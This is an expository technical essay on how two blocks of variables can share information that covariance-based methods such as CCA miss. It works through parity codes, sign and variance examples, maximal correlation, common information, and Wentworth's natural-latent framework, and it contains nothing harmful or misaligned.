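# Shared information with zero correlation: parity, sign and variance codes that linear methods miss

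## Background: measuring what two distant groups of variables share

Two groups of variables can each contain the same hidden information in full even when no variable in one group correlates with any variable in the other, and four coins are enough to build an example. Most standard tools for finding relations between groups of variables rely on correlations, so they detect no relation in such cases.

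Two rooms each hold a pair of coins. Someone tosses a fifth coin out of sight. If it lands heads, they arrange each pair so that its two coins match; if it lands tails, they arrange each pair so that its two coins differ. Separately for each room, they choose at random, with equal odds, between the two arrangements that fit: two heads or two tails for a matching pair, heads-tails or tails-heads for a differing pair. A visitor who sees the first pair then knows whether the coins in the other room match, but each of those coins is still equally likely to be heads or tails.

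Each pair of coins here is a *block*, meaning a group of observed variables that one treats as a unit. A patch of an image, a stretch of time or a set of neurons can serve as a block too. The fifth coin is a *shared latent*, written Λ: a hidden variable that two blocks A and B both carry information about. In this case the blocks share it perfectly, because either block alone is enough to compute it. (The arrangement is the simplest example of a parity code.)

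### From mutual information to canonical correlations

Mutual information registers dependence of every form. It is the number of bits by which learning one block reduces uncertainty about the other, on average:

I(A;B) = Σ p(a,b) log₂ [ p(a,b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

The sum runs over all joint outcomes and is zero only when the blocks are independent. In the coin example, the four coins have 16 conceivable arrangements, but only 8 can occur, each with probability 1/8. If the two rooms were independent, each arrangement would have probability 1/16. The ratio of these probabilities is 2 for every arrangement that can occur, and the base-2 logarithm of 2 is 1, so the rooms share exactly one bit, which is Λ.

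The trouble with mutual information is that it needs the whole joint distribution. For two blocks of a hundred yes-or-no variables each, that is a table with 2²⁰⁰ entries, and no data set will ever fill it. Covariance is far cheaper. For two variables x and y, with E standing for the average,

Cov(x,y) = E[xy] − E[x]E[y]

The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, and it lies between −1 and 1. If we score heads as +1 and tails as −1 and take one coin from each room, the two coins match half the time, so their average product is zero and so is their covariance.

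With two blocks there is one covariance for each pairing of a variable in A with a variable in B. The grid of these numbers is the *cross-covariance matrix*, C, with entries

Cᵢⱼ = Cov(Aᵢ, Bⱼ)

Two blocks of a hundred variables need only 10,000 such numbers. For the coins, C is a two-by-two grid of zeros.

A large matrix of covariances is hard to read, and the usual way to condense it is the *singular value decomposition* (SVD), which splits the matrix into a sum of simple layers:

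C = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Here u₁ is a list of weights on the variables of A and v₁ is a list of weights on the variables of B, both scaled to length one. These weights are chosen to make the covariance between the two weighted sums as large as possible, and the singular value s₁ is that covariance. Each later layer is defined the same way, except that its weights must be at right angles to those of all earlier layers. The *rank* of the matrix is the number of singular values above zero, which is also the number of separate linear channels between the blocks.

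Singular values depend on units. Record one block in millimetres instead of metres and they all grow a thousandfold. *Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) removes this dependence by maximising correlation instead of covariance:

c₁ = max Corr(uᵀA, vᵀB) over all weights u and v

Later canonical correlations c₂, c₃ and so on come from repeating the search among weighted sums uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The idea goes back to Jordan in 1875 and Hotelling in 1936. Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2025), in *Canonical Correlation Analysis*, review its theory and list uses in genomics, neuroscience, ecology and finance. They also show that the canonical correlations and their weights are equivalent to the covariance matrices, so CCA adds no information beyond the covariances. If C is zero, every canonical correlation is zero.

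This matters because analysts use canonical correlations to test whether two data sets are independent, as Bykhovskaya and Gorin note. For the coins, the estimated correlations shrink towards zero as the tosses accumulate, just as they would if the two rooms had no connection. Any other *linear method*, meaning a method whose only information about the relation between the blocks is the covariance matrix, also misses the connection.

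### Why look for information at a distance

What distant blocks share matters partly because of a proposal about where concepts come from. A litre of gas contains an astronomical number of molecules, but predicting its effect on the rest of an engine requires only a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure. Similarly, a gear consists of a vast number of jostling atoms, but the rest of the gearbox responds only to its angle of rotation. The researcher John Wentworth turned this pattern into a hypothesis in the 2021 introduction to a research project, *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*.

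The *natural abstraction hypothesis* consists of three claims. First, for most physical systems, the information relevant far away fits into a summary with many fewer dimensions than the system itself. Second, these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought, such as trees and cars. Third, a wide variety of minds, including artificial ones, will learn roughly the same summaries. Wentworth became interested in the hypothesis through AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. People care about trees and other people, not the positions of atoms, so it would help a great deal if a machine's internal concepts matched theirs. Wentworth treated the first two claims as empirical and the third as mainly a matter of proving theorems.

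Wentworth argues that distance picks out the important information because whatever lies in between wipes out the rest. Billiard balls bouncing without friction in a box keep their total energy and their number, while chaos scrambles every other detail of their positions and speeds. Wentworth's September 2021 update, also titled *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, gives a general version called the Telephone Theorem. It applies to a block of variables surrounded by successive layers, each of which screens off everything inside it from everything outside. The mutual information with the block cannot rise from one layer to the next, and since it cannot go below zero, it has to level off. Where it has levelled off, the remaining information passes on intact, carried by quantities that are exactly equal in two parts of the system. Over long enough distances, information therefore either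 survives perfectly or disappears, which makes perfectly shared latents the main target.

### Mediation and redundancy

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) formalized this idea as two conditions on a latent Λ and two blocks X₁ and X₂. The first, *mediation*, requires the blocks to be independent given Λ.

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)

Their example is a die of unknown bias. Early rolls help predict later ones only because they reveal the bias, so they don't help someone who already knows it. The second condition, *redundancy*, is that either block alone determines Λ.

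Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂

The colour of a bicycle meets this condition for small patches of a photograph of the bicycle, to the extent that any one patch reveals the colour. A latent that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is nearly a natural latent, because each chunk of the gas reveals it and well-separated chunks have almost nothing else in common.

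Real cases rarely fit exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the misfit in bits. For redundancy, the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing one block, H(Λ|Xᵢ), must be at most some small ε. For mediation, the limit applies to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the true distribution is from one that obeys the equation.

The two conditions are useful together because of a theorem: any latent that mediates between the blocks determines any latent that is redundant across them. Intuitively, information present in both blocks must have come through whatever connects them. Any two natural latents over the same blocks are therefore the same variable under different labels. Now suppose two agents make the same predictions about the blocks, and each has a latent that fully explains how the blocks interact. If one agent's latent is natural, it must be a function of the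 other's, so the other agent can translate it into their own terms.

Wentworth and Lorell give a numerical example in which someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes the median of each batch (the side that came up more often). All biases are equally likely at the start. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The majority side is only approximately redundant, because an observer who has seen the second batch still has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines the majority side to within about 0.12 bits.

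A linear method would easily detect that coin's bias. A bias towards heads raises the average of every flip in both batches, and the correlation between any flip in one batch and any flip in the other is 1/3. In the two-room example, "same or different" can be computed from either pair alone, and given the answer the two pairs are independent. The fifth coin is therefore a natural latent with no error in either condition, even though all the correlations are zero. The definition doesn't require f₁ and f₂ to be weighted sums, and in this example they are products.

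### Wentworth's linear experiment

The direct way to find such summaries in a large system is to compute what one block of variables reveals about a distant one. In general, this requires summing over every possible setting of the noise in between. That calculation belongs to the class #P, which covers problems of counting the solutions to a puzzle, and no efficient method is known for the hardest problems in the class. Wentworth therefore began in 2021 with an artificial system in which the whole calculation reduces to matrix algebra.

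In a *linear-Gaussian network*, each variable is a weighted sum of its parents, the variables with arrows pointing into it, plus its own independent noise from a bell curve. The variables are then jointly Gaussian, so their averages and covariances determine the entire distribution. C therefore contains everything two blocks share, and its rank is the number of dimensions a summary needs.

That rank also has an exact meaning on the network diagram. A *trek* between two variables is a route that runs backwards along the arrows from one of them to a common source and then forwards to the other. *Trek separation for Gaussian graphical models* (2008) used treks to characterise when part of a covariance matrix loses rank, and *Nested Covariance Determinants and Restricted Trek Separation in Gaussian Graphical Models* (2018) restates the result as a formula. Barring coincidental cancellations among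 the weights, the rank equals the smallest number of variables that cut every trek between the blocks, so a low rank indicates a bottleneck. In an example from *A Versatile Causal Discovery Framework to Allow Causally-Related Hidden Variables* (2023), all treks between two blocks of three variables run through two hidden variables, and the rank is two.

Wentworth's network had 50,000 nodes on a random mesh of triangles in the plane, so most pairs of nodes were many steps apart, as in physical space. If the links are weak, noise destroys all information over a distance, and if they are strong, the whole system moves as a single variable. Wentworth set the link strength near the boundary between the two, reasoning that a world that yields compact summaries there should yield them anywhere.

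The test took two far-apart neighbourhoods, of 109 and 129 nodes, and computed the SVD of their cross-covariance matrix, Cov[X,Y]. At most seven of the 109 singular values were distinguishable from zero, and Wentworth thought the true number was about three. His slides *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, from the Topos Institute's May 2021 summit *Finding the Right Abstractions*, list the leading values of such a spectrum as roughly 598,000, 121, 0.19, 0.001 and 0.0002.

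Because the values fall so steeply, the count depends on where rounding error begins. Wentworth put the line at around a hundred-millionth of the largest value, which is reasonable for this kind of computation. But these are raw covariances, which depend on the variables' units. Two weighted sums that barely vary can have a tiny covariance and still be almost perfectly correlated, and only a CCA would distinguish that from a weak relation. "About three dimensions" is a fair but imprecise reading of the result.

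The cross-covariance between the first neighbourhood and a third again gave about three dimensions, and at most eight. When Wentworth compared the two summaries of the first neighbourhood, one from each pairing, their leading two directions matched almost perfectly, with correlations of about 0.996. As the hypothesis predicts, largely the same part of the first neighbourhood mattered to both distant ones.

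Wentworth checked whether the summary was simply a list of the nodes on the neighbourhood's edge, since those nodes screen off its interior. The number of summary dimensions stayed flat as the neighbourhood and its edge grew, which ruled this out. Other runs gave two to five dimensions. On a different type of random network, where no two nodes are far apart, summaries had 10 or 12 dimensions, and those computed from different vantage points agreed only sometimes.

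All of this happened in a world that was linear by construction. Wentworth's argument for expecting it to carry over was that a linear-Gaussian model should be a good approximation to any system with smooth dynamics and small noise. Zoom in far enough on a smooth curve and it looks straight, and if the noise is small the system never strays out of the straight-looking part. The picture Wentworth had in mind was a solid object in a warm bath, its molecules tugging elastically on their neighbours while heat jostles them. The same calculation might even serve to inspect a neural network, Wentworth suggested, provided linear approximations worked well on it. (By September Wentworth had given up on the linear route, because of chaos.)

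That argument does not apply to the four coins. A coin takes only two values, so there is no small region around its average in which a product of two coins is approximately a weighted sum. In Wentworth's network, a cross-covariance matrix whose singular values are all zero would mean that two neighbourhoods share nothing. The coins produce such a matrix but share one bit. This leaves open what a zero singular value proves about a system that is not known to be Gaussian.

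## What zero cross-covariance rules out and what it leaves open

When two blocks are independent given a latent, the latent can produce covariance between them only by shifting their means. It may also change the variables' spread or how variables within a block depend on each other, but these changes don't affect the cross-covariance matrix C. A short lemma makes this precise.

### The conditional-mean lemma

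The *conditional mean* E[A|Λ] is the average value of block A for a given value of Λ. It is a list with one number for each variable in the block, and the list may change as Λ changes. If A and B are independent given Λ, then

Cov(A,B) = Cov(E[A|Λ], E[B|Λ])

To prove this, take one variable Aᵢ from the first block and one variable Bⱼ from the second. For any fixed Λ the two are independent, so the average of their product is the product of their averages:

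E[AᵢBⱼ|Λ] = E[Aᵢ|Λ] E[Bⱼ|Λ]

Averaging both sides over Λ turns the left side into E[AᵢBⱼ]. E[Aᵢ] and E[Bⱼ] are the averages of the conditional means, so subtracting E[Aᵢ]E[Bⱼ] from both sides leaves Cov(Aᵢ,Bⱼ) on the left and the covariance of the two conditional means on the right.

For the coin of unknown bias, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0, the conditional mean of each flip is the bias itself. If the bias is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, its variance is 1/12, which is also the covariance between any two flips. A single flip has variance 1/4, so the correlation is 1/3. In the two rooms, each coin averages zero whether its pair matches or differs, so the conditional means are constant and their covariance is zero.

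The cross-covariance is zero even if only one room's conditional mean given Λ is constant. Suppose a lamp replaces the coins in the second room, lit for "same" and dark for "different". The lamp follows Λ perfectly, but its covariance with each coin in the first room is still zero.

For a latent with only two values, zero covariance also requires a constant conditional mean in at least one block. Let Λ take its two values with probabilities p and 1−p. Between them, let the conditional mean of A move by a list of amounts a, and that of B by b. The lemma then gives

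Cov(A,B) = p(1−p) a bᵀ

If a binary latent shifts the mean of a variable in A and the mean of a variable in B, those two variables have a nonzero covariance. The cross-covariance matrix has rank at most one, however many variables the blocks contain. A latent with k values can raise the rank to at most k−1.

The same requirement holds for a latent with any number of values if both blocks respond to it in the same way, as two equal chunks of gas respond to their temperature. Then E[A|Λ] and E[B|Λ] are the same function of Λ, so each diagonal entry of C is the variance of a conditional mean, which is zero only if that mean is constant.

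That leaves one other route to zero, which is cancellation. Let Λ be −1, 0 or 1 with equal odds, and let A = Λ and B = Λ². Both conditional means move, but B falls as Λ goes from −1 to 0 and rises again as it goes from 0 to 1:

Cov(A,B) = E[Λ³] − E[Λ]E[Λ²] = 0

Whether the conditional mean of A is constant depends on the choice of latent. B shows only whether Λ is zero, so the two blocks perfectly share Λ² rather than Λ. The mean of A is zero given either of the two values of Λ², so with Λ² as the latent, the example is an ordinary case of a constant conditional mean.

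When variables take more values, cancellation can also make their covariance zero even though they share a latent perfectly. Let A take the values −3, −1, 1 and 3 equally often, and let B be 1, −3, 3 and −1 in the corresponding cases. Each determines the other, so they share two bits. Their products are −3, 3, 3 and −3, which average zero, as do A and B themselves. But the zero covariance depends on the exact numbers. If the 3 in A were a 4, the covariance would be −1/4. A constant conditional mean can have a cause that doesn't depend on such a coincidence. In the coin example, it follows from a symmetry, because turning over both coins of a pair produces an equally likely arrangement with the same value of Λ. Cancellation that depends on exact numbers is therefore probably rare in nature, while symmetries are common.

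### What a zero does prove

The best linear prediction of B from A is a weighted sum whose weights come from multiplying C by the inverse of A's covariance matrix. If C is zero, all the weights are zero, and the best linear prediction of each variable in B is its mean, whatever the value of A. The same holds for predicting A from B. If A and B can have any joint distribution, a zero C proves only that linear prediction of one from the other does no better than predicting the mean.

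Zero cross-covariance implies independence if the two blocks are jointly Gaussian, as in Wentworth's network. When C is zero, their joint density splits into one factor for A and one for B. Yang and Pan (2015), in *Independence Test for High Dimensional Data Based on Regularized Canonical Correlation Coefficients*, state that jointly Gaussian blocks are independent exactly when every canonical correlation is zero. Their test of independence adds up the squared canonical correlations of a sample.

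Estimated canonical correlations can be large even when the true ones are all zero. For two independent blocks of 100 variables each, observed 1,000 times, the limiting formula that Yang and Pan use gives a range of 0 to 0.6 for the sample values. The zeros in this section are properties of the true distribution, and establishing one from data requires many more observations than variables.

The word "jointly" matters. Let Z follow a standard bell curve, and let s be +1 or −1 on the toss of a separate fair coin. Set

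A = Z, B = sZ

The bell curve is symmetric, so B has the same distribution as A. Their covariance is E[sZ²] = E[s]E[Z²] = 0. However, A and B always have the same magnitude, so A determines B up to its sign. On a scatter plot, the points fall on two crossed diagonal lines. The pair is not jointly Gaussian, because the sum A + B is exactly zero half the time, which cannot happen for a Gaussian variable with nonzero variance.

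The shared latent is |Z|. Given |Z|, the signs of A and B are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, so |Z| is an exact natural latent, and the conditional mean of each block is constant. |Z| is also continuous and can be recovered exactly from either A or B, so their mutual information is infinite. Checking that each variable has a bell-shaped histogram would not reveal any of this.

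### Correlation between functions

Correlation would have found the link if it had compared |A| with |B|. *Maximal correlation* extends the search to every possible function of each block:

S(A,B) = max E[f(A) g(B)]

Here f and g each have mean zero and variance one. If no pair of functions attains the maximum, S is the limit that they approach. Maximal correlation is zero only when the blocks are independent. To see why, let f indicate whether A falls in some set of outcomes and g whether B falls in another, both standardized as above. If these have zero correlation for every choice of sets, every joint probability is the product of the separate probabilities, so the blocks are independent.

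For blocks with finitely many states, an SVD finds the best functions. Huang, Makur and colleagues (2019), in *On Universal Features for High-Dimensional Learning and Inference*, start from a matrix with one row for each state of one block and one column for each state of the other. Its entries are

[P(a,b) − P(a)P(b)] / √(P(a)P(b))

The singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on of this matrix yield an exact expansion of the joint distribution:

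P(a,b) = P(a)P(b) [1 + σ₁f₁(a)g₁(b) + σ₂f₂(a)g₂(b) + …]

Each fᵢ is a feature of A, each gᵢ is a feature of B, and all have mean zero and variance one. Each fᵢ has correlation σᵢ with its partner gᵢ and zero correlation with every other feature in either block. The σᵢ are singular values, and the largest, σ₁, is the maximal correlation. If every σᵢ is zero, the joint distribution is P(a)P(b).

The two rooms need a single term. Each pair of coins has four equally likely states, and the matrix entry is 1/4 where both rooms match or both differ, and −1/4 elsewhere. Such a matrix has one singular value above zero, and it equals 1:

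P(a,b) = (1/16) [1 + a₁a₂b₁b₂]

The paired features are the products a₁a₂ and b₁b₂, which are perfectly correlated.

Huang and colleagues also applied the approach to images of handwritten digits. They divided each image into sub-blocks, extracted features shared across the sub-blocks without using labels, and trained a classifier on those features. Its error rate was 3.02%, compared with 3.05% for a three-layer neural network. The information shared between parts of an image therefore included most of what identifies the digit. For larger blocks, the full matrix is too large to compute, so practical methods search a restricted family of functions built with kernels or neural networks.

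### Degree of dependence

A simpler way to describe what covariance misses is by the *degree of dependence*, the lowest polynomial degree in each block at which features of the two blocks become correlated. Ordinary correlation has degree one in each block. For A = Z and B = sZ, the degree is two in each, because A² and B² are equal but A has zero covariance with both B and B². The degree can differ between blocks. When A = Λ and B = Λ², it is two in A and one in B, because A² equals B.

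For bits scored ±1 there is an exact bookkeeping, known as Fourier analysis on bits. Any square is 1, so powers drop out and only products of different bits remain. Write χ_S(a) for the product of the bits of A in a set S, and χ_T(b) for the product of the bits of B in a set T. The *cross-coefficient* of S and T is

c(S,T) = Cov(χ_S(A), χ_T(B))

The blocks are independent exactly when c(S,T) is zero for every pair of non-empty sets. Every function of a block of bits is a weighted sum of such products, so if all cross-coefficients are zero, no function of A has any covariance with any function of B. This includes the indicator functions from the previous argument.

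C contains only the cross-coefficients for which S and T each contain one bit. Two blocks of two coins have nine cross-coefficients, and C contains four of them. In the two-room example, those four are zero, and so are the four that combine a single coin from one room with the pair from the other. Only the coefficient that combines both pairs is nonzero, so the degree of dependence is two in each block.

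C misses far more cross-coefficients when the blocks are larger. For two blocks of 100 bits, it covers 10,000 of about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. Including all products of up to two bits in each block raises the count to about 25 million. A computer can handle that many, but the number grows quickly with each further degree.

Jointly Gaussian variables are the exception. If two of them have correlation ρ, the singular values in their expansion are |ρ|, |ρ|², |ρ|³ and so on, each belonging to a polynomial of matching degree. With a correlation of 0.5, the best quadratic features have a correlation of only 0.25. The linear feature always has the largest singular value, so maximal correlation equals |ρ|, and if ρ is zero, all of these singular values are zero.

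For Gaussian blocks, maximal correlation is the largest canonical correlation. The canonical correlations also fix the mutual information, as Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, explain:

I(A;B) = −½ [log₂(1−c₁²) + log₂(1−c₂²) + …]

### Two meanings of common information

Mutual information measures the number of shared bits but doesn't identify a variable that carries them. Information theorists have proposed two definitions of such a variable, which correspond to the two conditions on a natural latent.

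Peter Gács and János Körner asked in 1973 for the richest variable that each block can determine alone:

K(A;B) = max H(Λ), subject to Λ = f(A) = g(B)

H(Λ) is the entropy of Λ, the average number of bits needed to specify it. The constraint is the redundancy condition, which Karakasis and Saad illustrate with two camera systems that label traffic at an intersection. One uses the label "car" where the other distinguishes sedans from SUVs. The finest labelling that both can always agree on is light vehicle, heavy vehicle or person.

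Aaron Wyner started from mediation in 1975, and asked for the most economical variable that explains all the dependence:

W(A;B) = min I(A,B;Λ), subject to A and B being independent given Λ

Two microphones that record one speaker fit this definition better. Each adds its own noise, so neither recording determines the voice exactly, but given the voice, the recordings are independent. Wyner's quantity W is also the least information that must travel over a link shared by two receivers when a sender delivers A to one and B to the other without wasting any bits overall.

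The three measures always come in the same order:

K(A;B) ≤ I(A;B) ≤ W(A;B)

The three measures are equal exactly when the blocks are independent given the variable that attains K. Wentworth and Lorell give the same criterion for the existence of an exact natural latent. In the two rooms, each measure equals one bit.

A little noise makes the three quantities differ. With a fair bit and a copy that flips one time in ten, all four combinations of values occur. No non-constant label computed from one bit can therefore always match a label computed from the other, so K is zero. The mutual information is 0.53 bits, and Wyner's quantity is 0.87 bits. In Wyner's best explanation, both visible bits are noisy copies of a hidden bit, each wrong about 5% of the time. Even someone who sees both visible bits can't be sure of the hidden bit's value, so explaining the dependence takes information that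 neither block contains.

### Correlated Gaussians have no exact natural latent

Maximal correlation determines whether K is above zero. If a varying quantity can be computed from A alone and also from B alone, then a function of A always equals a function of B, and their correlation is 1. Karakasis and Saad credit Hans Witsenhausen with the converse, that under mild conditions a maximal correlation of 1 guarantees such a quantity exists. They also note that a canonical correlation of 1 proves it exists, but smaller canonical correlations don't rule it out, because the quantity may be a nonlinear function of each block.

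For two Gaussian variables whose correlation lies strictly between 0 and 1, maximal correlation is below 1, so K is zero and they have no exact natural latent apart from a constant. The same is true of Gaussian blocks whose canonical correlations are all below 1. Two variables with a correlation of 0.9 share 1.20 bits, but none of those bits belong to a quantity that can be computed from either variable alone, and a variable that fully explains their dependence needs 2.12 bits.

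How near such a pair can come to having a natural latent depends on two kinds of error. The mediation error is I(A;B|Λ), the dependence left over given Λ. For redundancy, I(Λ;B|A) measures how much B would still teach about Λ to someone who has already seen A, and I(Λ;A|B) does the same with the blocks exchanged. (This is more lenient than the measure H(Λ|Xᵢ) that Wentworth and Lorell use, because it ignores any randomness in Λ that neither block could reveal.) Expanding the mutual information in different orders links the errors for any latent and any distribution:

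I(Λ;B|A) + I(Λ;A|B) = I(A,B;Λ) − I(A;B) + I(A;B|Λ)

If mediation is exact, the last term is zero and the first term on the right is at least W. For a Gaussian pair with positive correlation ρ, W exceeds the mutual information by log₂(1+ρ), so at least one of the two redundancy errors must be ½log₂(1+ρ) or more. This minimum is 0.46 bits at ρ = 0.9 and rises towards half a bit as ρ approaches 1. At exactly ρ = 1 it drops to zero, because the two variables are then the same and either can serve as the latent.

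Allowing some mediation error helps. Erixhen Sula and Michael Gastpar solved a version of Wyner's problem in which a limited amount of dependence may remain, and combining their solution with the identity above gives the best compromise. The variables then have a correlation of ρ/(1+ρ) given Λ. The mediation error and both redundancy errors are equal, at 0.18 bits when ρ is 0.9 and approaching 0.21 bits as ρ approaches 1, and no latent can make all three smaller.

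The floor matters less when the variables share more information. At a correlation of 0.5, they share only 0.21 bits and the floor is 0.085 bits, about 40% of the total. At 0.999, they share 4.5 bits, so an error of 0.21 bits is minor. Strongly correlated Gaussian blocks can therefore have good approximate natural latents, and a method like Wentworth's can find them.

Correlated Gaussian pairs are thus the reverse of the two rooms, which have an exact natural latent but no correlation.

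### Zero depends on how the variables are recorded

Covariance depends on which variables are used to describe a block, and the same block can be described in many ways. Suppose the visitor to each room writes down the product of the two coins and then the first coin, instead of the two coins in order. No information is lost, because the product and the first coin determine the second. The first entries from the two rooms now have a correlation of 1, so CCA finds the link.

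An invertible change within each block can also hide shared information from covariance. For example, two blocks might contain the same ±1 bit, each alongside a private random ±1 bit. Replacing the shared bit in each block with its product with that block's private bit makes every covariance between the blocks zero, but multiplying by the private bit again recovers the shared bit.

Such recodings have to be nonlinear. Karakasis and Saad point out that canonical correlations stay the same under any invertible linear change of variables within each block, so rotating or rescaling the data cannot hide a link from CCA or reveal one. Mutual information, maximal correlation and both kinds of common information stay the same under every reversible recoding, linear or not. The degree of dependence can change, as in the two rooms, where it falls from two to one when the visitor takes notes differently.

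Covariance detects any dependence between two blocks if each possible state of a block has its own variable, equal to 1 when the block is in that state and 0 otherwise. Any function of the block is then a weighted sum of these variables, so C is zero only if the blocks are independent, and CCA returns the maximal correlation. This takes four variables for a pair of coins and 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, for a block of 100 bits.

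## Parity codes: shared bits that no pair of variables reveals

Write a₁ and a₂ for the coins in the first room and b₁ and b₂ for the coins in the second, with heads as +1 and tails as −1. The two pairs must either both match or both differ, which amounts to one equation:

a₁a₂ = b₁b₂

It holds exactly when the number of tails among the four coins is even. A number's *parity* is whether it is even or odd, and a *parity code* is an encoding in which the latent is the product of several ±1 bits. Programmers write the bits as 0 and 1 and call the same operation XOR.

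### The four-bit case in full

Eight strings satisfy the equation, and each has probability 1/8.

| a₁ | a₂ | b₁ | b₂ | Λ = a₁a₂ = b₁b₂ | a₁b₁ | a₁a₂b₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
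| −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |

Every column contains four +1s and four −1s, so it averages zero. The last two columns show only one product of two coins and one product of three, but the rule is the same for all four coins, so the products of the other pairs and triples also average zero. Counting single coins, the four coins have 15 possible products, of which 14 average zero and one, the product of all four, is always 1.

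Any three of the coins take each of their eight combinations once, so they are independent and fair, and together they determine the fourth. Each room has four equally likely states and the two rooms together have eight, so H(A) = H(B) = 2 bits and H(A,B) = 3 bits. The rooms therefore share 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 bit.

*Understanding interdependency through complex information sharing* (Rosas, Ntranos and colleagues, 2015) uses a smaller version of this example, with two fair coins and a third variable that is their XOR. The correlation matrix and the table of pairwise mutual information are both the same as for three independent coins, even though mutual information would detect any nonlinear relation within a pair. With four coins, even a complete table for every three of them would not reveal the link.

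The equation also doesn't specify which coins share a room, and what two blocks of variables share depends on how the variables are divided between them. If a₁ and b₁ were in one room and a₂ and b₂ in the other, the rooms would still share exactly one bit, but that bit would be a₁b₁, which is independent of a₁a₂.

### Longer parities and unknown subsets

The construction works for any number k of coins per room. We toss a fair coin for Λ. In each room, we toss k−1 fair coins independently and set the last one so that the product of the room's coins is Λ. Each room then has k bits of entropy and the two together have 2k−1, so they share one bit regardless of k.

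To find which averages vanish, take the product of some of the coins in the first room, leaving out at least one. Given Λ, those coins are independent and fair, so their product averages zero for either value of Λ. The product of all k coins equals Λ itself. The conditional-mean lemma applies to such products as well as to single variables, so a product from one room has zero covariance with a product from the other unless both are complete. The joint distribution is therefore

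P(a,b) = 2⁻²ᵏ [1 + (a₁a₂…aₖ)(b₁b₂…bₖ)]

Any polynomial of degree below k in the coins of A is a weighted sum of incomplete products and a constant, so it has zero covariance with every function of B, including the product that equals Λ. Nonzero covariance requires a degree of at least k in each block. With ten coins per block, only one of the 1,046,529 cross-coefficients is nonzero.

An investigator analyzing data would rarely know which bits take part. Suppose each block has 100 bits, the product of three bits in A equals the product of three bits in B, and everything else is independent coin tosses. Each block contains 161,700 triples, so there are about 26 billion ways to pair a triple from A with a triple from B, and exactly one of those pairs is correlated. If a guess has two of the three bits in A right and the third wrong, the covariance is zero, the same as with all three wrong. An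 investigator therefore can't improve a guess bit by bit, which is why searching for long parities takes so much computation.

### Recoding a block

The recoding with one 0-or-1 variable for each state of a block, called a *one-hot code*, makes a parity linear. The covariance between a state of the first room and a state of the second is P(a,b) − P(a)P(b), which is 1/8 − 1/16 = 1/16 if the states have the same parity and 0 − 1/16 = −1/16 if they don't. With the states in the order ++, −−, +−, −+, the cross-covariance matrix is

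| | ++ | −− | +− | −+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **++** | 1/16 | 1/16 | −1/16 | −1/16 |
| **−−** | 1/16 | 1/16 | −1/16 | −1/16 |
| **+−** | −1/16 | −1/16 | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| **−+** | −1/16 | −1/16 | 1/16 | 1/16 |

This matrix has rank one. Its singular vectors put a positive weight on the two matching states and an equal negative weight on the two differing ones, and that weighted sum is Λ up to scale. CCA returns a correlation of 1. This works only if the one-hot code covers the state of the whole block. One-hot coding each coin separately doesn't help, because the indicator for heads is (1 + a)/2, a linear function of a.

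A block of k bits needs 2ᵏ indicators, but prior knowledge sharply reduces the number of variables needed. If a three-bit parity is hidden among 20 bits, someone who knows which three bits it uses needs one extra variable, their product. Someone who knows that it uses three bits, but not which ones, needs 1,140 products, and someone who knows nothing needs 1,048,576 indicators. In the last case, each state appears about once in a million observations, so the sample canonical correlations are meaningless without many millions of observations.

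Sometimes the recoding happens in the measurement. James and Crutchfield (2016), in *Multivariate Dependence Beyond Shannon Information*, imagine three probes in a cluster of neurons, each touching two neurons and reporting their joint state as a digit from 0 to 3. They compare two distributions of readings. In the first, the six neurons form three pairs, and the two neurons in each pair are at different probes and always agree. In the second, three neurons, one at each probe, always agree, and the other three obey a parity rule. Rewriting each digit as two bits makes the rules obvious.

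The two distributions are much harder to tell apart from the digits alone. Every entropy and every mutual information, conditional or not, is the same for both. Ten standard algorithms for learning network diagrams from data returned three unconnected nodes in both cases. So mutual information can detect a parity, but the amounts of information don't show that it is a parity. Gács and Körner's common information does differ, at 0 bits for the first distribution and 1 bit for the second, but that bit is the one that three neurons copy, and the parity rule contributes nothing to it.

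### Is parity a natural latent?

Whether parity meets both conditions depends on what counts as a part. Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem assumes that two agents can agree on some way of dividing their observations into parts. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture the parts as separated in space or time, though the mathematics doesn't require it. Parity meets both conditions exactly if each room is one part, but not if each coin is a part.

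There are two versions of redundancy to check. The strong version, which Wentworth and Lorell now use, requires each unit alone to determine the latent. The weaker version, from the earlier post *Natural Latents: The Math*, requires only that the remaining units still determine the latent when any one unit is removed. The versions are equivalent for two units but can give different results for more, as they do here.

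| Units | Does one unit alone give Λ? | Does Λ survive the loss of any one unit? | Dependence left given Λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms of k coins | Yes | Yes | None |
| The 2k single coins in the two rooms | No | Yes | 2 bits in total, 1 bit between any coin and the rest |
| The n single coins in one row, with Λ as the row's parity | No | No | 1 bit in total, 1 bit between any coin and the rest |

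In the second row of the table, losing a coin does no harm because the other room is still complete. But someone who knows Λ and all the other coins in a room can work out the last one. Each coin has only one bit, and all of it is leftover dependence, so mediation fails as badly as it can for each coin. The total leftover dependence is two bits, one from each room.

The third row is worse still. Fair coins in a single row are already independent, so there is no dependence to explain and a constant would serve as the natural latent. Conditioning on their parity makes them dependent.

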